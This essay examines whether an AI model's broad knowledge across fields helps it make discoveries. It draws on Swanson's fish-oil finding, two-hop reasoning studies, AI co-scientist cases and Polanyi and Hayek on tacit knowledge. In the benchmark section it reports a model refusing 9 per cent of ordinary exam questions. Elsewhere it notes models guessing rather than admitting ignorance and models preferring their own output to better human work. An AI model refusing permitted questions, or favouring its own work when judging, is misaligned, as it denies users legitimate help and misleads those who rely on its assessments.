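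Some of that improvement may come from larger models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size among open models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from size.

A model that has more knowledge does not necessarily invent less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more when it lacked the answer, so the two scored the same. In the current results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of invention, at 4 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has one of the next lowest rates, at 8 per cent, so developers can evidently train a model to admit ignorance without first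 teaching it much.

Error rates also depend on the kind of fact. Li's models gave wrong founding years on 37 to 47 per cent of questions about them but almost never named a wrong capital city. Any four-digit number in the right range looks plausible as a year. Drug doses may be similar, and a physician who trusted a wrong dose would be worse off than one who got no answer.

### Looking things up

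Retrieval avoids the storage limit, because a searchable library can be as large as people choose to make it. It helps with rare facts and recent events, and with private files if their owners allow access. Models have become good at it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 scored 94.2 per cent on DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions by searching the web.

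A model still has to know roughly what it is looking for. Jackson and colleagues point out that it needs enough stored knowledge to understand the abbreviations and context in a question before it can search well. It may also not search at all if it is confident in a false answer. People also have difficulty searching for answers outside their own field. On GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 per cent, while skilled people from outside the field get 34 per cent even with access to the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

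An AI system that searches for information also picks up errors in its sources. Li's audit checked obscure Wikidata entries against other web sources. About 95 per cent of the founding years passed, but three quarters of the company headquarters failed, often because the company had moved.

A long context window lets a model work directly from whole documents, but reading them costs money. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words, at $8 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in 2024, so it would fill that window about 6,000 times and cost around $48,000 to read once. Rereading text that the system has already processed and saved costs 98 per cent less.

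The model took an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. This is a more realistic guide to the cost of looking up a fact than the cost of reading all of Wikipedia, though many of the tasks involve much more than finding information. A 500-token answer from memory costs about two cents. Search and long context can mostly make up for missing knowledge when somebody has already framed the question well. They are too slow and expensive to replace stored knowledge when a model has to notice, in the middle of other work, that a fact from a distant field is relevant.

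### Expert-level tests

The best-known test of breadth of knowledge is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors created because leading models were already scoring above 90 per cent on popular older tests. In early 2025 the best model scored 8 per cent on the new exam. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured Claude Fable 5 at 53 per cent, in a run that cost about $2,200.

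That is a remarkable range for a single system, although a specialist who needed an answer from another field would normally ask a colleague.

The score does not measure how much knowledge the model had stored, because many of the questions test reasoning more than recall. A later 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, has equal numbers of reasoning and recall questions. Company policy also affects scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the exam's questions. In another company's tests on GPQA Diamond, it scored 93 per cent when the testers passed refused questions to an older model and 56 per cent when they counted refusals as failures.

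Exam writers also choose the problem, include the relevant details and make sure there is one correct answer. A physician with a puzzling patient has to identify the problem and find the relevant details before any stored fact is useful, and often cannot be sure there is a single correct answer. Exam writers also have to know the answers themselves, so a perfect score would not show whether the model could connect two facts that nobody had yet put together.

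## Does knowing many fields let a system find what specialists miss?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up. Swanson was not a physician and had done no experiments, but he had noticed that two groups of medical researchers had each published half of the argument for this treatment, apparently without reading each other's papers.

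He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". If one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C. But nobody will draw that conclusion if nobody reads both literatures, even though both findings are published. Specialisation makes this more likely, because when each person reads less, there are more pairs of papers that no single person has read.

Swanson started from the disease, according to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such links. He found a few reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then looked for papers on those blood properties with no mention of Raynaud's in their titles, and learned from them that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Fish oil also makes platelets less likely to clump, which they tend to do in these patients. According to *A systematic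 review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson did this first analysis by hand, from titles.

A clinical test soon followed. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, with neither patients nor researchers knowing which, and exposed them to cold water. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients who had Raynaud's without another disease and had an attack in the first test, five of the eleven on fish oil got through a later test without one, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients who had Raynaud's alongside another disease did not benefit.

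Swanson (1989) wrote in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, that the trial supported his main point. That seems fair, although different results in one or two patients could have changed the outcome. It is less clear that specialists would have missed the idea. The three researchers gave their own reason for running the trial, that the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels cope with a shortage of blood, so they may well have thought of it without Swanson.

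The finding did not lead to much research, either. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) found five papers on Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about Swanson's method, one was the trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients who had Raynaud's as part of a blood disorder. Swanson had more success with other links, such as the one between magnesium and migraine. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) reports that clinical researchers have independently confirmed much of his work.

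### Too many pairs to check

A general AI that remembered most of medicine would have read both literatures, but it would still have to pick out the useful connection from an enormous number of pairs of papers that have nothing useful to do with each other. A million findings make about 500 billion pairs, using the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2. At one second a pair, a single reader would need about 16,000 years to compare them all, while ten thousand copies of a model would need about 19 months.

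Ten thousand copies of a system would take about nineteen months to check every pair among a million findings. At two cents for each short answer, roughly what a leading model charges, this would cost $10 billion, though a cheaper model could cut that a great deal. A million is also a low figure. Wren worked with 12.9 million medical records, and if each held a single finding, checking every pair would take the same ten thousand copies about 260 years. Some discoveries also need three facts, and a million findings make about 170,000 trillion triples.

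Picking out the valuable pairs is harder than reading them, because nearly all of them are worthless. Suppose 500 of the 500 billion pairs are valuable, and a model recognises all 500 but wrongly approves one in every thousand worthless pairs. It would approve 500 million bad ideas along with the 500 good ones. If its owner then had to test each idea on patients, the search would have achieved very little.

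Wren found much the same thing in practice. His program linked any two genes, diseases, drugs or other items that appeared in the same abstract, which produced 10.9 million links among about 113,000 items, an average of 193 links each. A typical item could therefore connect in two steps to as many as 37,000 others, or a third of the total. The number is often higher, because a few words are linked to almost everything. "Blood" alone appeared in 17.5 per cent of the records. So the program could easily connect Raynaud's to fish oil, as it could to most other items. When Wren ranked the candidates by how many intermediate links they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. His own, more refined measure put it 1,512th.

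Better filters help. In *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, researchers used only records from before Swanson's discovery and trained a program to discard unhelpful intermediate concepts. Along with limits on the types of concept allowed and a different ranking method, this moved fish oil up from 141st to 45th. Someone with the money for three clinical trials would still not have reached it.

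### Choosing what to combine

Economists have built a theory of growth on this arithmetic. In Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), people make new ideas by combining old ones (recombination), and each success can then be combined with other ideas. In an example from *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a society starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred produces a good idea, the society gains 49 new ideas. Its 149 ideas then make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield another 61, and so on.

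Progress of this kind is slow at first and then explodes. By the sixth round there are 153 million untried pairs. If each one cost a million dollars to investigate, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million of them. From then on, the society's growth depends on how much it can spend on trying ideas, not on how many it has. Weitzman concluded that the limit lies mostly in our ability to process "an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

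This weakens the case that breadth alone will produce discoveries. Someone who already has more combinations than they can try gains little from a machine that supplies more. To help, the machine would have to try combinations using fewer resources, or be better at choosing which ones to try.

How much a larger search is worth depends on how the value is spread among the combinations. Charles Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each combination as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. (He is a different economist from Benjamin Jones, who named the burden of knowledge.) Suppose first that the values follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a combination is worth more than *x* is e^(−θ*x*), where θ is a constant. The best of *K* draws then grows roughly as

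ln *K* / θ

After a million draws, the best draw is worth about 13.8/θ. Ten thousand times as many draws raise that to about 23/θ, only two thirds more. Under a Pareto distribution, in which a few combinations are worth far more than the rest, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is *x*^(−β), and the value of the best draw grows as *K*^(1/β), where *K* is the number of draws. If β is 2, the same ten-thousandfold increase makes the best draw a hundred times more valuable.

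The value of brute search could be small or huge, depending on how the quality of ideas is distributed, which nobody has measured directly. Jones argues that the steep rise in patents and papers fits thin-tailed distributions such as the exponential. This is some evidence, though the number of papers is only a rough measure of the number of ideas.

People do not combine ideas at random. When a colleague was explaining how many combinations there are, the economist George Akerlof is said to have objected that most of them are like chicken ice cream. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never even occurred to him. Benjamin Jones made a similar point in a 2026 San Francisco Fed talk, *AI in Research & Development*, saying that nobody looks through the spice rack for rocket parts. He thinks AI has an advantage because it knows far more ingredients than any person,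 but the space of combinations is too large to search without judgement.

Newness is a poor measure of discovery because new facts are easy to produce. The blogger Andy Masley asked Anthropic's Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would equal the cost of renovating the city's main railway station. The answer was about half a billion. Masley rightly uses this to show that AI can obviously create new knowledge, since probably nobody had believed that before.

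Broad knowledge may be more useful for judging combinations of ideas than for supplying them. Judging whether an idea from chemistry is worth trying in kidney patients requires knowing enough about kidneys to notice how it could fail, and enough about chemistry to know whether anyone has already tried it. Part of the pivot penalty that researchers face when they change fields probably comes from lacking this knowledge. A system that knew both fields well could quickly reject most bad combinations, much as Poincaré did.

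Whether AI has that judgement is disputed. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI as a tool for searching through combinations and treat human judgement as indispensable, especially where data are scarce. But they say this is an assumption for perhaps ten years, and do not rule out that machines will acquire such judgement.

### Can a model put two facts together?

A system must also be able to combine the facts it has learned. Early experiments showed that storing two facts in the same set of parameters does not guarantee this.

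Berglund and colleagues reported the simplest failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79 per cent of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33 per cent when given the parent's name and asked for the famous child. More text mentions such pairs in one order than in the other. A model that learns "A is B" in training may not be able to infer "B is A", though it usually can if the sentence is in its context window.

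*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, why training on a fact in one direction can leave a model unable to recall it in reverse. The two directions belong in different blocks of a parameter table, and training on the forward one leaves the reverse block at zero. Developers can reduce the problem by training a model to predict both ends of a statement. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that such models store a single fact they can recall in either direction, and the models seem to store a separate entry for each direction instead.

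Swanson's discovery required using a finding in the reverse direction. The papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, but someone starting from Raynaud's has to ask what makes blood thinner. The training text probably states a famous fact in both directions, but it may state a finding that appears in only a few papers in just one.

Two-step questions match his reasoning more closely. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to find 86 and then radon. It can reason in writing, putting down 86 before looking for the element, or it can try to answer immediately.

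In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine facts they have learned, using invented people so that no model could have seen the answers before. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They also gave the models 450 worked examples about other couples to teach them how to combine such facts. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models generally did well when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they didn't, even though they knew each fact perfectly.

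The models could still answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact from their original training. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often answer the question "Who created Kevin's favourite language?" But two findings from separate literatures are, almost by definition, not in the same document.

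The reason has to do with how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text. It passes its calculations through a series of layers and cannot go back to an earlier layer while working out a token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer with eight layers on invented facts and examined what happened inside it. By the fifth layer it had found the middle term. The later layers then had to look up the second fact, but they had mostly learned the simpler job of turning an answer already found by the lower layers into output. The model could use a fact as a second step only if it had done so in other training examples. If a fact had appeared only on its own in training, the model failed however long the training went on.

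Writing out the reasoning avoids this problem. Once the model has written "86", that text is fed back in at the first layer, so the second step becomes an ordinary one-step question. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect by running the calculation through the same layers twice.

Large models have also improved at answering without writing out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, posted around the start of 2026, using questions that relied on facts they had learned in training. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 per cent of two-step questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-step questions right and 34 per cent of three-step ones. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. Printing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent. The numbers contain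 no information, but they give the model more tokens over which to calculate.

Small models still struggle to answer two-step questions directly. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu and Li reported that this ability barely emerges in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and that 500 tokens of unrelated background text remove most of the gain over guessing. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer correctly answered almost no questions whose middle term had been absent from its two-step training examples. Their redesigned network answered nearly all of them correctly when trained only to predict answers, but its accuracy rose and then fell when it was trained to predict every token, as language models are.

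Joining two facts is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a system that can reason in writing, but all these questions specify where to start and which relations to follow. Swanson had no such question to work from, and had to pick blood thickness out of everything known about Raynaud's, a condition in which fingers go white in the cold. If someone had asked which food affects blood thickness in people with Raynaud's, a librarian could have found the answer in an afternoon. A model without that question would face the same difficulty as Swanson, because it can only write down a middle term that it has some reason to think of.

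### Why had models made no discoveries?

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised almost everything people have written had not made "a single new connection" that led to a discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure for one might treat the other. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him in full. Its author recalls joking in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and we just hadn't asked them, but was less sure by early 2025.

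One answer is that models retain less than Patel assumed. They lose many rarely mentioned facts, which may well include the few reports of thick blood in Raynaud's patients. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models did retain a great many facts that nobody had connected.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, offers two others. The first is that a model's parameters do not change while people use it, so it cannot build on what it worked out yesterday. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia, and knows of no one with that condition who has produced a major new idea. The second is that a model does nothing until someone prompts it, whereas people keep thinking when they have no task and sometimes make a connection in the shower.

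Gwern proposes a "daydreaming" loop as a remedy. A program picks two stored facts at random and prompts a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that score well go back into the store, where they can combine with other facts. The loop can therefore reach three-way combinations without searching for them directly, as long as some pair among the three is interesting enough to keep. Since almost every pair yields nothing useful, Gwern guesses that the loop might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

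The loop depends heavily on the second model, and Gwern recognises the danger that the search will find ideas that merely fool this critic. The danger is serious, because Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gave a different answer in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025). He had been an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he was good at predicting the answers to questions that other people had set. He thinks models have the same weakness to a greater degree, because training rewards output that agrees with what people have already written, whereas Copernicus and Einstein had to doubt accepted ideas. On this view, a model could have knowledge of every field and still never challenge what everyone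 believes.

If Gwern is right that frozen parameters and the lack of background thought hold models back, a model should rarely produce anything new in response to a single prompt. If Wolf is right, a model might answer hard questions that people put to it but still be poor at finding questions of its own.

### Hypotheses that worked in the laboratory

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system similar to Gwern's loop, except that a scientist sets the goal. Some agents built on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, while others criticise them and rank them by comparing them with one another.

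Its best-known success concerns pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread among many species of bacteria. They make their own protein shell but not the tail they need to get into a cell. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found by experiment, but had not yet published, that cf-PICIs take tails from different viruses and so can enter different species. After two days, the system ranked that explanation first. Penadés told New Scientist (*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?*, 2025) that everything was already in print, but in different bits, and that the system had put it together. One bit was his team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs steal tails, which the team had supplied. The system did infer the explanation, and this might have saved the team years. But the bits all came from one small field, so knowing many fields contributed little.

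The same system suggested treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Researchers at Stanford University used small clumps of human liver tissue to test three classes of drug it had proposed, and two reduced the scarring. One of the drugs that worked, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment, so the system did cross from one specialty to another. But an outside expert told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

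Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, report that it suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and identified ripasudil, a drug that did this in laboratory cells. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and proposed what to try next. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil for glaucoma. Going from one eye disease to another is a fairly short step, but no specialist seems to have been pursuing it.

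In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a task where broad knowledge was more likely to help. They asked it for pairs of drugs approved for conditions other than cancer that might together attack breast cancer cells and spare healthy ones. Three of the first twelve pairs they tested worked together better than the known combinations they used for comparison. They then showed GPT-4 the results and asked again, and three of the next four pairs also had a positive effect. Drugs for high cholesterol, fungal infections and alcoholism belong to different specialties, and few oncologists know them all well. It would help to know how many randomly chosen pairs would have done as well.

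All four cases are in biomedicine, and all the evidence comes from cells, tissue or bacteria rather than patients. They show that models can generate hypotheses worth testing in a laboratory. There is less evidence that models can connect distant fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical method that astronomers used to sharpen blurred pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope and that doctors later adopted. None of the systems above carried an idea between fields nearly that far apart.

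### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics provides more cases, and the results are easier to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

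This largely answers Patel's question. A model can produce many new results that mathematicians had been looking for, without hints about the method. A single prompt was mostly enough, so the joke about not having asked was partly right. The model also did not need years of idle thought, which counts against the stronger reading of Gwern's answer.

Wolf's answer holds up better, because people had already chosen the 4,000 problems as worth solving and stated them precisely, which is a large part of research. Gwern could also reply that the essay was about insights that nobody asks for.

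It is much harder to tell whether knowledge of many fields made the solutions possible. A model might solve an open problem by using a theorem from a distant area, or by pushing the area's own methods further than anyone had tried to. The number of problems solved doesn't distinguish between the two. Mathematicians would have to check each proof to see whether a specialist in that problem would have known every ingredient. Until they do, the release is strong evidence that models can reason their way to new mathematics, but only weak evidence that knowing many fields helps them do it.

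An earlier episode is a clearer example of breadth. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them. He had listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution, as TechCrunch explained in *OpenAI's "embarrassing" math* (2025). The announcement was wrong to claim original solutions, but GPT-5 had found papers Bloom didn't know about, and these were undiscovered public knowledge in almost exactly Swanson's sense.

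Mathematics also suits this sort of search because, when a program can check a proof, a model can discard a million failed attempts without anyone having to read them. No program can check a million proposed treatments this way, so the 500 million false leads in the earlier example would still be a problem in medicine.

### Where scientists point the machines

Even if AI can connect distant fields, scientists may not use it that way. In January 2026, James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* in Nature, a study of 41 million research papers that used a language model to identify those involving AI. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports that scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, but their work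 clustered in established areas. The study found that the range of topics covered shrank by nearly 5 per cent.

Scientists who use AI may differ from others in many ways, such as having larger laboratories, so the tools may not have caused all of this. Most of the papers also came before general-purpose language models, and the AI in them was often a specialised program for finding patterns in data. Scientists with such a program have a good reason to work where there are large data sets, which are mostly in heavily studied fields. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a broadly knowledgeable system could find, though it does suggest that people will not necessarily ask it to look in unfamiliar places.

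Bazzichi and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion with an economic model. Firms in it choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but pay better when they succeed. The power of AI to help is

λ = *m*^φ α^κ (1 − α)^(1 − κ)

where *m* is how productive the AI is, α is the share of research tasks it does, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. As firms hand over more tasks, they at first attempt more distant combinations, then retreat to nearby ones. With full automation the best distance falls to zero.

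That last result follows from the formula, because when α is 1, the term (1 − α) is zero and so is λ, however good the AI is. The model therefore assumes that AI is useless for research without people. The three economists justify this by pointing out that AI favours well-studied areas and that firms with similar tools will tend to get similar suggestions. Those are reasonable worries about current tools, but they don't show that a system able to do the whole job would be worth nothing. A firm could also tell its system to avoid whatever its rivals' systems were likely to suggest, though it would still have to pay for the failures.

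## Can a machine learn what nobody has written down?

Don Swanson could link fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome because researchers had already published both findings he needed. But much useful knowledge is never written down, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse, or which floor the spare dialysis machine is on today. Michael Polanyi thought that people cannot put some of it into words. Friedrich Hayek thought that it is scattered among too many people, and goes out of date too quickly, for anyone to collect it.

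### Polanyi's cyclist

Polanyi's best-known statement of his view, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), has the example of a cyclist. When cyclists start to fall to the right, they turn the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes them upright again. How sharply they have to turn depends on how far they are leaning and how fast they are going:

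1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

Here *r* is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, *v* the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean needs only a quarter of the curvature. Cyclists follow this rule, though hardly any of them could state it. Learning the formula wouldn't help a beginner much, since nobody can measure θ and solve for *r* while trying to balance.

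Polanyi explains tacit skill in terms of attention. A skilled person relies on many details while attending to something else, such as the road or the music. To describe the details, they have to attend to them, and then the details no longer work in the usual way. A pianist who starts watching their own fingers, for example, may have to stop playing. A skill can therefore be tacit even if someone can describe it. For instance, a physicist can write down the cyclist's rule, but the cyclist can't ride by following it.

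Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be passed on by example. Apprentices watch a master, copy what they see and accept correction, and they can pick up rules that the master doesn't consciously know. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need the rules in words either. Engineers build face-recognition software by giving a network many labelled photographs and adjusting its parameters until two pictures of the same person produce similar outputs, rather than by writing rules about facial features. Software now routinely recognises faces, which was Polanyi's own example of a tacit skill. Language models have also learned to write "a lovely little old clock" and not "an old little lovely clock", although few of the people whose text they learned from could explain why.

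Polanyi's argument is therefore strong against programming, where someone has to spell out every rule, but much weaker against training. Training still needs a record that contains the cues an expert responds to. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) mentions eye-tracking and transcripts as sources from which AI can extract experts' habits. But if a nurse reacts to the smell of a wound or the weakness of a patient's grip without saying so, a model can't learn that cue from a transcript of the shift.

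### Hayek's planner

Hayek was arguing with the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. In his 1945 essay, he argued that the board could never have that information. It includes which lorries are about to make a journey half empty, and which warehouse has surplus stock that someone could use if supplies stopped. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani gives the example of a pencil, whose wood, graphite, rubber and metal come through different chains of production. No one person could reconstruct them all.

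Hayek argued that the people who have this sort of knowledge can't just report it, because it "cannot enter into statistics". To produce a total, a statistician has to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and the decision may depend on those differences. A figure for the nation's spare lorry space doesn't help someone who needs to move a piano from Leeds on Thursday, and it would be out of date by the time it was ready. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, with prices supplying what that person needs to know about everyone else.

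In a 2023 column, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek's argument to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could cope with truly dispersed knowledge. This seems too strong. A central office with a language model could read ten thousand messages such as "half full, leaving Leeds on Thursday", keep every detail instead of just adding up the lorries, and match each lorry to a piano. It would still face the more basic problem that somebody has to send the message.

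### Moving the knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into portable records and by letting one decision-maker process far more of them. They work this out with an economic model of who should own what.

Suppose a company has a headquarters and two cafés, each run by a manager. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes before the parties bargain over the proceeds. Managers who could leave and keep a working café get a better deal, so they have more reason to make the effort. If they can't pass on what they learn, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens, because the ovens are useless without that knowledge. The managers should then own the ovens, as Hayek concluded.

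Now suppose that software can extract the same knowledge from sales data. Headquarters can own the ovens and the knowledge together, and it can make the cafés' decisions fit each other. Central ownership is then certain to do better if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value, before the multiplication, that a manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

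With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With a hundred cafés and the same α, a headquarters that can follow twenty of them needs λ to exceed about 6. If AI lets it follow all hundred, a λ of 1.2 is enough. In this example, the ability to process the reports still matters a great deal even when the knowledge is easy to move.

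Most of the historical evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These firms centralised some local decisions long before language models existed, but the local knowledge they needed was easy to collect because tills record every sale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite figures showing that single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Computers may have contributed, but so may big chains' power to bargain with suppliers.

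AI can also move knowledge from head office to local managers. A café manager whose AI system knows as much about suppliers and tax as head office does might need head office less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect centralised control to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. A harder problem for their argument is that someone has to acquire local knowledge before software can extract it. They warn that centralisation may weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills. A manager who gains nothing from knowing the neighbourhood may stop learning about it.

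### What stays out of reach

Some facts are never recorded. A ward sister may know that two of her nurses work badly together, and a regular customer may be planning to move away. More sensors would capture some of this, and a camera could show where the dialysis machine is. But cameras cost money, the law restricts where people can put them, and they can't record a plan that someone hasn't mentioned.

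People also keep facts to themselves on purpose. A supplier who would accept £80 for a part has a reason to ask for £100. An employee who suspects that the company is collecting her methods in order to replace her may describe them badly. Greater intelligence helps a little, because a clever buyer can infer something from how the supplier bargains, but the supplier can use a clever system too. The problem Hayek described was mainly that knowledge is dispersed, and that knowledge is even harder to collect when the people who hold it benefit from hiding it.

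For a bodily skill such as surgery, reading every textbook would be only a start. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed folding laundry, buttoning a shirt and throwing a curve ball among the things that competent people did more reliably than machines. Video of a surgeon shows where the hands went, but not how hard they pressed. Even a complete record of the forces would suit only a robot with similar hands, and any other robot would have to practise. Polanyi's argument doesn't rule out such practice, because a robot can fall off a bicycle and adjust just as a child can.

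Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add rare cases to the list, since a system trained on past records does worst where records are few. They cite evidence that people keep an advantage on rare diagnoses. They expect all these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That is probably right for rare cases and bodily skill, but it is less obvious for secrets, because better technology doesn't remove the reasons for keeping them.

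### Learning after deployment

A new employee also starts without local knowledge but picks it up within weeks. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so it has to store what it learns at work outside them.

The simplest place for an agent to keep what it learns on the job is a memory file, where it might write "the finance team wants totals in euros" and find the note next time. Notes work well for local knowledge, since most of it is easy to state, but badly for skill, because a note can hold only what the agent managed to put into words. A model gets its skills in training from millions of examples, without needing any rules, yet it has to record anything it works out on the job as a list of maxims for later sessions, like those that Ryle's chess player taught his opponent.

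A long context window can hold the examples themselves. Claude Opus 5 has a million-token window, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. That is roughly 750,000 words, or 25 working days for someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day. So the window could hold about five weeks of office life, if somebody recorded it all, while an experienced employee has had years of it.

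How much a system carries over from one step to the next can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent with the benchmark's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with a more powerful set of supporting tools. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* implies that the stronger set-up preserved the model's reasoning between steps. If that was the main difference, a system with fixed parameters can learn a good deal within a single task, provided it keeps its earlier reasoning. However, the games are much shorter than a job, and their rules don't depend on the preferences of particular people, such as a finance team.

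The remaining method is to retrain the model on its own work. Developers collect records of finished tasks, mark which ones succeeded, and adjust the parameters to make the successful actions more probable. This can improve skills that no note could capture. But someone has to judge success, and it may take months to find out whether a business plan was any good. Training on new material can also damage old abilities, and it takes many examples. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models had to see a fact about 1,000 times to store it efficiently, while a new colleague usually needs to hear a simple fact only once.

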